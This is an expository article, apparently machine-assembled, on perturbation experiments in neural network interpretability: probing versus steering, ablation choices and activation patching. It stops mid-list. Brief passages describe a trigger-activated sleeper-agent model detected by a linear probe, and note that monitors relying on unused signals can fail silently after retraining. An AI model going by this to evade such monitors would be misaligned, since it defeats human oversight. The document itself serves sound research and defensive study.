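# Distinguishing correlational from causal control in neural network perturbation studies

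## Perturbation experiments, and what correlation, causal relevance and control mean

A perturbation study of a neural network changes some of the numbers it computes internally and measures how its output changes. Researchers use such studies to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer a dangerous question, and to test whether internal changes can switch that behaviour on or off. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Neuroscientists have long run similar experiments on brains by silencing, damaging or stimulating groups of neurons.

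Researchers can easily claim too much from the results. An internal quantity may correlate with a behaviour without affecting it, and a change that affects the output may still not help produce the desired behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often describe correlations in causal terms, and that methods that look effective on a benchmark then frequently fail under new conditions.

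### Activations, directions and probes

Most of the experiments are on transformer language models. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes along the way. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input.

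A transformer layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive, and the running sum at a token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum. In slightly simpler notation, and without the rescaling steps between layers, the stream after layer n is

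hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's initial vector and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention module and MLP. The additive form is convenient for experiments. A researcher can subtract one component's contribution, or add a vector of their own, and let the later layers carry on from the altered sum.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. When only two answers matter, such as "True" and "False", the difference between their logits is called the margin. If the margin is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", a positive value means "True" is more probable.

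An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Researchers often find that activations for inputs involving some concept lie further along a particular direction than activations for other inputs. A common way to find this direction is to take the average activation over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. The dot product of a new activation with the direction gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αv, which pushes the network towards the concept with a strength set by α.

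A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input or output from a network's activations, without changing the network. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, define as the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to all four would not change it.

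### Baseline run, changed run, comparison

In a perturbation experiment, the researcher runs a network twice on the same input and compares the outputs. The first run is an unedited baseline. In the second, the researcher removes, replaces or adds to an activation at a chosen layer and position, and the rest of the network computes from the edited value. The weights are also the same in both runs, and the researcher can fix or remove any randomness in how the model picks its words, so any difference between the outputs must come from the edit. Experiments on living brains never allow such a clean comparison, because no two trials start from exactly the same state.

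The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of edit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of feature directions, to break the residual stream into features, and then subtracted selected ones. An answer counted as flipped if the True/False margin changed sign. Some features carried weight in a probe for truth and also ranked high in a separate test of how sensitive the margin was to them. Removing these flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered to the probe but ranked lower in the sensitivity test flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped about 1 per cent.

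Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the probe's score, and the ranking reversed. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed its score by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the features that flipped the most answers. A researcher who measured only the probe's score would have concluded that the wrong set of features was the more influential.

### Three claims of rising strength

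The claims that researchers draw from this kind of work differ in how much evidence they need.

**Decodability** is the claim that activations predict a variable better than chance. In Joshi and colleagues' example, refusal is decodable from a layer if the activations there predict which prompts the model refuses. This would not show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may hold another concept that influences both those activations and the model's answer.

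**Causal relevance** means that changing a component changes the output in some way. This definition follows what philosophers call the interventionist or manipulationist view of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on this view, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known modern versions. X is a cause of Y if some change to X would also change Y, provided the change overrides whatever normally sets X and affects Y only through X. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm.

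Pearl distinguishes observing that X has the value x from setting X to x, which he writes as do(X = x). Researchers can easily set a value in a neural network by overwriting an activation and leaving the remaining computation intact. If this changes how often the model refuses, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. They do not allow the conclusion that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to trick the model.

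The requirement that the change reach Y only through X is harder to meet than it looks, and it led one group to change the title of its paper. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples early but begins to answer new ones correctly only thousands of training steps later. Before the network generalises, its internal representations concentrate in fewer dimensions, which they measure as a fall in "spectral entropy". To prevent the fall, they perturbed the network during training by blending 90 per cent of each example's representation with 10 per cent of another's. The network then took about 19,400 steps on average to generalise, compared with about 14,400 without the blending. Generalisation was also delayed when they held the overall size of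 the weights to its normal course, so weight size does not explain the delay.

Earlier versions of the paper called this evidence causal. The current version calls it "interventional", including in the title, because the blending may have slowed learning by unmeasured routes, such as altered gradients or a disturbance to the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps. The experiment did intervene on the representation, and generalisation did come later, but this does not establish that the delay came about through the entropy. The paper says that a fully causal answer would need randomised changes to the entropy with all other training variables controlled. One proposition still names entropy collapse "the primary causal driver of generalisation". The reason for the new wording is sound, and it also applies to much perturbation work that still describes its evidence as causal.

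**Reliable control** means that changing a component moves a chosen behaviour in the intended direction, on new inputs, with side effects inside stated bounds. Causal relevance is a much weaker claim. Deleting the output of an entire layer could change many of a model's answers, which would make the layer causally relevant to all of them without giving anyone control over any one. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour dependably even after they have identified an internal mechanism and confirmed it by intervention, and that an edit that works on one model or task may fail on another.

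### A copy that the output ignores

A network with two internal units is enough to show that decodability differs from causal relevance. Let the input x be +1 or −1. Unit h1 takes the value of x, unit h2 copies h1, and the output y equals h1. The network answers "yes" if y is positive and "no" if it is negative.

Across all inputs, h2 predicts the answer perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the input is −1, adding 5 to h2 changes the unit from −1 to 4, but y is still −1 and the answer is still "no", because nothing downstream of h2 affects the output. Adding 5 to h1 instead changes y to 4 and flips the answer. The two units always have the same value in unperturbed runs, so observing more of those runs would not tell them apart, but a single edit does.

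A probe trained on both units faces the same problem. Its weight could be all on h1, all on h2, or split evenly between them, and since the units are equal, all three probes would score any given example identically. But they have different effects when used as steering directions. If the input is −1 and we add twice the probe's weights to the units after the network computes them, the output becomes +1 with the probe on h1, stays at −1 with the probe on h2, and becomes 0 with the even split.

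Real networks contain such copies. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Probes could recover the number of objects in a picture with high accuracy from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but overwriting those activations no longer affected the network's count. In the middle layers, overwriting activations flipped the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. So a component can be causally relevant even when probes recover little about the variable from it, and a researcher who searches only where probes do well will miss some causally relevant components.

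*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with human vision. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

### A margin that rises while the answer stays the same

Perturbing h2 in the copied-unit network had no effect. A perturbation can also fail more subtly, even when its effect is perfectly regular. Suppose a model chooses between a wanted answer and an unwanted one, and the margin is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. A researcher steers the model at four strengths, or doses.

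| Dose | Margin | Answer with the higher logit | Probability of the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | unwanted | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | unwanted | 5% |
| 2 | −2 | unwanted | 12% |
| 3 | −1 | unwanted | 27% |

The rank correlation between dose and margin is 1, the highest possible value, because the margin rises with every increase in dose. But a model that always gives its most probable answer gives the unwanted answer at every dose, even though the dose would appear to control the model's answer in a plot of these results.

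An ordering effect is regular structure that a quantity tracks, or that a perturbation induces, without a reliable change in the target behaviour. The structure may be a ranking of examples, a shift in activations or a change in the form of the output. The term does not refer to the sequence in which a researcher applies several perturbations, so whether the result depends on which of two components is removed first is a separate question. *Order Is Not Control* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between order and control.

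The perturbation in the table is causally relevant to the margin, not merely correlated with it, because the researcher set the dose and the margin changed. The perturbation did not change the chosen answer, so a causal claim is incomplete unless it names the outcome.

In the last column of the table, the wanted answer goes from about one run in fifty to about one in four, assuming the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities and only these two answers are possible. That is a real gain for someone who wanted the answer to come up more often, but a failure for someone who needs it every time. The four measurements, all below zero, cannot show whether the straight line continues to a margin of +1 at a dose of 5, which would flip the answer. It may, but a stronger push may also damage the model's output before the margin gets there.

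### What monitors and steering methods need

Decodability is often enough for monitoring a model, because a detector only has to flag harmful behaviour. The signal it reads need not be part of the mechanism that produces the harm. Barez and colleagues cite work on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector on the model's activations identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent, even though the researchers had built it from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous.

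A monitor does need to track the outcome its user worries about. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on five language-model set-ups detected whether the researchers had injected an error with an AUROC above 0.98. The same approach predicted whether the error would spoil the final answer at roughly chance (0.47 to 0.53), so it would not be useful for forecasting failures. If a monitor relies on a copy of information that the model doesn't use, later training could also alter or remove that copy without changing the model's answers. The monitor would then go wrong, and its user could not tell from the model's behaviour.

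Steering requires more than detection does, and a probe's success at detection is weak evidence that steering along its direction will work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes probes that helped detect hallucination, the production of false statements, in several models, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of the errors. An operator with such a probe can have the system decline to answer or look up the facts, but cannot use the probe's direction to correct the answer.

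Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a direction that detects a behaviour sometimes controls it and sometimes doesn't. The direction that detected whether a model would produce clean JSON (a standard data format) also switched the output format when added to the activations. Another direction perfectly detected, from the fifth layer on, whether a person or thing named in the prompt really exists, but it was nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to the direction that made the model refuse. Galeone warns against using that angle to test whether a behaviour can be steered. The steerable case differed from the other in how the directions worked when he tried them out.

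## Why a variable that predicts behaviour may be a poor means of changing it

Both of Galeone's directions were good detectors, but only one of them switched the behaviour it detected. A probe can detect a behaviour without controlling it because researchers train the probe to separate two groups of activations, and it can use any information that separates them. Steering requires a direction that the network's later layers respond to. Those layers play no part in training the probe, so a very accurate probe may point along such a direction or well away from it.

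### Correlates of the label

A probe that predicts a property may be detecting something correlated with it. A probe for nouns and verbs could score well by memorising which words are usually nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised to detect this. These give every distinct word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels contain no grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

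Features of the prompt can also make a probe look more informative than it is. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) conflict with a user's request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe predicted which side the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where chance is 0.5. But a classifier that saw only facts about the prompt, such as which two instructions were in conflict and how they were worded, reached 0.80. The probe should therefore be judged against 0.80, which leaves a gain of 17 points.

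Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar problem with question difficulty. A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times for each token. Kirin trained a probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of such a model's reasoning, whether its answer to a logic question would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a classifier using the model's confidence in its own tokens and simple facts about the question did about as well. But difficulty doesn't account for all of the signal, because when the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time.

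*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that control robots from images and written instructions. The researchers change the parts of the input that a property depends on and check whether the same probe's output changes to match, without retraining. They call this strong decodability. A probe that relied on an accidental correlate should fail, but passing doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it chooses an action.

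Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a method called amnesic probing to test whether a model relies on the information a probe reads. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the probe's directions from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If performance does not fall, the model was probably not relying on those directions. If it does, they mattered in some way, but the deletion also removes any other information that lies along them.

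### How a probe cancels noise

A probe can be a poor steering direction even when its label is sound and the network uses the information. In a simple case, an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and there are two classes of examples, one with a concept and one without. On average, h₁ is higher by 1 when the concept is present and h₂ is the same in both classes, so the mean difference, Δμ, is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because much of the same noise enters both.

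Scoring examples by h₁ alone gives an AUROC of about 0.76. Scoring them by h₂ alone gives 0.5, which is chance, but h₂ helps to estimate how much of h₁ is noise. Because the two coordinates share noise, a high h₁ is more likely to reflect the concept when h₂ is not also high. The score h₁ − 0.8h₂ uses this relationship to subtract some of the noise from h₁. The two classes still differ by 1 on average, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36 and the AUROC rises to about 0.88. The best probe therefore points along (1, −0.8), which gives h₂ a large weight even though h₂ does not depend on the concept.

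The general rule is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. A probe w gives an activation h the score wᵀh. The classes' average scores differ by wᵀΔμ, and the score's variance within a class is wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the w that makes (wᵀΔμ)² as large as possible relative to wᵀΣw. Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to Δμ, and hence

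w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

In the example, Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so Σ⁻¹Δμ is (1, −0.8)/0.36. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the probe's. The AUROC of a linear score is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d′ is the difference between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the score within a class. d′ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for the probe and 1 for the mean difference.

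Suppose that the later layers use only h₁. A step of length 1 along the mean difference raises h₁ by 1. A step of the same length along the probe is (0.78, −0.62), so it raises h₁ by only 0.78 and lowers h₂ by 0.62. Because h₁ and h₂ normally rise and fall together, the probe step also gives the later layers an activation unlike those they usually receive. With thousands of coordinates, a probe has far more noise to cancel, and its direction can differ much more from the mean difference.

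The mean difference is still recoverable from the probe. Let Σₕ be the covariance of all the activations with the classes pooled, and π the share of examples that have the concept. Pooling adds the spread between the two class averages to the spread within them, so Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying this by the probe w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracketed term is a single number, so the result points along Δμ. With two classes of equal size, multiplying the example's probe (1, −0.8) by Σₕ gives (0.61, 0), which has no h₂ component.

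*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between filters and patterns in brain recordings. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recording channels, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A channel of pure noise can have a large filter weight, and a channel that carries the signal can have a weight of zero. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. A map of filter weights could lead the surgeon to the wrong place, even if the same weights would work well in a device that only has to recognise a mental state. Neuroscientists now commonly multiply a decoder's weights by the covariance of the data before interpreting them, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of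 Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions in artificial networks. In simulated two-dimensional data with a known concept direction and added distractor noise, the pattern recovered the true direction exactly, while the classifier's weights deviated from it to suppress the noise.

### What the later layers respond to

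The mean difference is a sensible first guess for steering because it is the average shift in the network's own activations when the concept is present. But the guess can be wrong because its derivation does not depend on what the later layers compute. If they computed h₁ − 0.8h₂ instead of h₁, a unit step along the probe would move the result by 1.28, compared with 1 for the mean difference, so the probe would be the better choice. The mean difference is also imperfect in the network with a copied unit, since it pushes the ignored copy as much as the unit that determines the answer.

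Another defect of the probe as a steering vector is that its direction depends on the units of measurement. If we store h₂ at ten times its size and divide by ten every weight that later layers apply to it, the network's output stays the same for every input. To give the same scores, the probe's weights must change from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.08). Adding those weights to the rescaled activation lowers h₂, in its original units, by 0.008 for every unit added to h₁, instead of by 0.8. The rescaling has therefore changed the intervention without changing the network's behaviour or the probe's scores. A mean difference scales with the activations, so it does not have this problem.

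Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", because a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a number, whereas a steering vector is a displacement of the activation. They propose dual steering, which reaches a chosen probe score with the smallest possible change to the model's output distribution. Ordinary addition takes the shortest step in activation space. When they steered verbs towards the third person in Gemma-3-4B, both methods reached the target, so adding a probe can work. Along the way, however, ordinary addition moved probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". The experiments cover only the network's final representation, just before it produces probabilities, and researchers usually steer at intermediate layers.

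A rise in the probe's own score doesn't show that steering worked, because adding αw to an activation raises the score by α times the squared length of w, whatever the rest of the network does. *RAPTOR* (2026) set the strength at each layer to drive the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001. This succeeded almost every time on every dataset, though some cases needed strengths of up to 249, compared with medians between about 4 and 12. The study then used a language model to judge the generated text separately, since success on the probe's scale does not guarantee good output.

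### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two tasks diverge in real models. They constructed a continuous family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the noise within each class. As λ grows the correction fades, and the direction turns into the mean difference. The term λI also solves a practical problem, because Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than the several thousand dimensions of an activation, and Σ then has no inverse. They state λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

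They tested 14 directions from the family in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and for sentiment. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out examples, and as a steering vector by how far it shifted the model's preference. For truthfulness, the preference was the margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering shifts the preference more, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

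In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. Probing worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten layers in each model, steering again worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

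Two of Sadeghi and Becker's measurements explain why directions at the probe end of the family steer truthfulness so weakly. Those directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, compared with 0.78 in the two-coordinate example. They also disturbed unrelated text somewhat less, but this allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the whole steering curve by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect. Their predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or higher, but were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where other parts of the push evidently helped, and too low throughout in Gemma.

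The probe steers worse, but it is less certain by how much. In the main runs, the text used for the probe differed slightly from the prompts used for steering, so the researchers repeated the experiment with matching text. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ, which is near the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Main runs | Matched text |
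|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The sentiment probes steer much worse with matched text. The 1.30 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. The best steering direction also changes with the setting. In the main sentiment runs, it was an intermediate direction that steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. With matched text, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Anyone who wants the strongest direction therefore has to search for it in the setting where they will use it.

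The study measured the models' preferences, not their answers, so a direction that does best in the comparison may still leave every answer unchanged. The steering comparison covers only two concepts, and the directions all come from a single formula. Within those limits, the finding that different directions work best for probing and steering held for every layer, text and budget the researchers tried, except one early layer.

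A direction can also steer a model while being poor at detecting the property it steers. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596, close to chance, but still shifted the answers' margin. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a larger gap for function vectors, which induce a task when added to activations. With one such vector, a model gave a word's first letter with a score of 0.960, but the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores, found the answer with a score of only 0.047. Part of this gap comes from the choice of decoder. In five of ten cases that the researchers re-examined, a small neural network could decode what the logit lens had missed.

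### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement, so they applied the map from model A to model B directly to it. Using A's probe on an activation from B requires mapping the activation back to A first, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map. Gemma's truthfulness direction had 62 per cent of the effect of Llama's own direction when transferred to Llama as a displacement, but it pushed slightly the wrong way when transferred as if it were a probe.

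Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's advantage over chance, measured by AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. This evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because an AUROC near its maximum of 1 changes little when a probe gets moderately worse. On the d′ scale, the probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of their advantage, and they kept a larger share than the mean differences in 9 of 12 comparisons. The comparisons also share three models, and the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have harmed the steering directions. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

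### Failures with other kinds of direction

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to find a direction for the conflict between system and user, and got three very different directions. The cosine between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant averaged 0.022 across layers, not much more than for two random vectors of the same dimension. All three directions still separated the outcomes, with accuracies from 0.81 to 0.97.

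They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts, such as one between an instruction to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. Steering with the Fisher discriminant, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Here λ was one millionth. If the activations varied about as much as Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same model, λ was roughly a ten-thousandth of τ, well inside the range where Sadeghi and Becker found almost no steering effect for truthfulness.

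The direction that worked, which raised the rate to 0.530, was an average of four probes, one trained on each conflict. The discriminant's failure fits the account of filters and patterns, but this success does not follow from it, because each probe is itself a filter. At a strength where the average reached 0.395, the single probes reached only 0.11 to 0.26. Averaging may have cancelled what was peculiar to each conflict and left what they shared, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers did not steer with the plain mean difference, so we can't tell whether it would have done better. The result comes from one model and four conflicts, and steering hardly changed the rate in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction.

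Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a steering failure that noise cancellation cannot explain, because they steered with a mean difference from the start. They studied the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished settled outcomes from open ones, and it also separated new prompts. Wagers were about 84 francs larger for each standard deviation along the direction. With controls for features such as topic and the size of the amounts, this difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

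Steering gave no evidence that the direction controls risk-taking. The median change in both the wager and the risk rating was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly whether the researchers pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", but if the direction controlled risk-taking, the two pushes should have moved the wager in opposite directions. The most direct reading is that the model represents whether an outcome is settled but makes little use of this when it chooses a wager. However, Walsh and Barkett's strongest push had a length of only 150. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker found activations about 40,000 long and used pushes of 1 per cent of that length. If activations in the smaller model are of similar size, 150 is less than half of 1 per cent of their length, and the null result may partly reflect a weak push.

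Kirin's looped model resisted a wider range of directions. He first checked the apparatus: at zero strength the steered model reproduced the normal output exactly, and the effect grew with the strength. He then chose the direction in seven ways:

- the probe's weights
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction
- the gradient of a probe's score
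- three small trained adapters, one derived from a classifier, one trained to raise the score of the correct answer, and one trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward

None of Kirin's interventions consistently improved performance on held-out questions, although they did change the outputs. The last adapter raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they do not rule out modest gains. Kirin also checked whether the perturbations he could apply missed the directions that separate correct from incorrect continuations. He found no evidence that they did, but his data had only eight correct examples. He names three explanations that remain open: a perturbation may spread through the loops nonlinearly, the strengths he could safely apply may have been too small, or the model may not have responded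 because nothing in its training tied these directions to the outcome. He would test the last explanation next.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also found decodable failures in medical language models that steering along a fixed direction did not correct. It cites similar results from tool-using agents, where a probe reached 99 per cent while the model still failed to act. If steering along neither the probe direction nor the mean difference changes the behaviour, another formula for the direction may not help. The later layers may not use the information, the push may have the wrong location or strength, or the behaviour may depend on something that no single direction captures.

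### Uses that remain for a probe

Training a probe takes little compute and can show whether and where information is present in a network. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used linear probes as a first test of whether activations predict a correct final answer, and found that the prediction improved towards the end of the model's reasoning. It then built steering directions by other methods. The covariance formula turns an already trained probe into an estimate of the mean difference, which researchers can test as a second candidate for steering.

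Probes can also help decide what to do with output that a model has already produced. Kirin used one to choose which answers to accept. Of the 70 per cent of answers that the probe ranked highest, 92.6 per cent were correct, compared with 88.4 per cent when answers were ranked by surface features such as length and confidence. The probe's advantage depends heavily on the method it is compared with. When used to pick the best of four answers, it found a correct one in 34 of 39 cases, compared with 23 expected by chance and 35 for a selector that used only surface features.

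A probe can also be used to choose when to steer, with a different direction used for the steering itself. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on factual questions, using a mean difference that made the models say "I don't know" more often. Applied to every question, it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, but it also made the models abstain on some questions they would have answered correctly. They then steered only the questions that a probe had flagged as ones the model probably could not answer. For the same loss of correct answers, the gain on uncertain errors rose from 25 to 29 points in Llama, from 12 to 25 in Qwen and from 15 to 17 in Gemma. Only Qwen met the criterion they had set in advance, which was to keep at least 80 per cent of the original gain with no more than half the original loss of correct answers.

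## Removing, replacing and adding activations, and what each test shows

Most of the steering experiments so far added a direction to an activation. Researchers can also remove an activation, or replace it with the value it takes on another input. Each kind of edit tests something different about the network, and the result can depend on implementation details. Many of the experiments edit attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention module. Others edit whole circuits, sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

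### What ablation puts in an activation's place

Removing an activation means overwriting it with a value that carries no information about the current input, because later layers still need some value to compute with. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random.

Suppose a unit has the value 11 when the right answer is "yes" and 9 when it is "no", and the two are equally common. Later layers subtract 10 and answer "yes" if the result is positive. Mean ablation sets the unit to 10, which leaves 0 after the subtraction and favours neither answer. Zero ablation leaves −10, which is ten times the normal result for "no". Resample ablation sets the unit to 11 or 9 at random, so the result has its normal size but the wrong sign half the time. All three methods remove the unit's information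 about the answer, but zero and resample ablation also insert false information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's value with the constant that does the least damage,

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. A random replacement that ignores the input can't do better on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants and a* is the best constant. If another such method does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing.

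They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage measured with the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than from the loss of the component.

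Mean and resample ablation also leave some information in place, because they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). If all the inputs are English sentences, a component that signals "this is English" keeps that signal under mean ablation but loses it under zero ablation. Keeping the signal is useful in a study of one narrow task, but the result may then depend on which inputs the researcher averages over.

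The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed weights instead of activations. Replacing them with the average of the whole weight matrix had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, because that average was close to zero. The results differed more from zeroing when column averages were used.

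In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers looked for a small part of a model that could do a task alone. Zero ablation was clearly harsher, since they had to keep more components to maintain performance. Nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, so it is worth repeating an ablation with a second replacement value before drawing a conclusion.

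### The three runs of activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on an input that the researcher has chosen for comparison. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, whose recommendations shaped current practice, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
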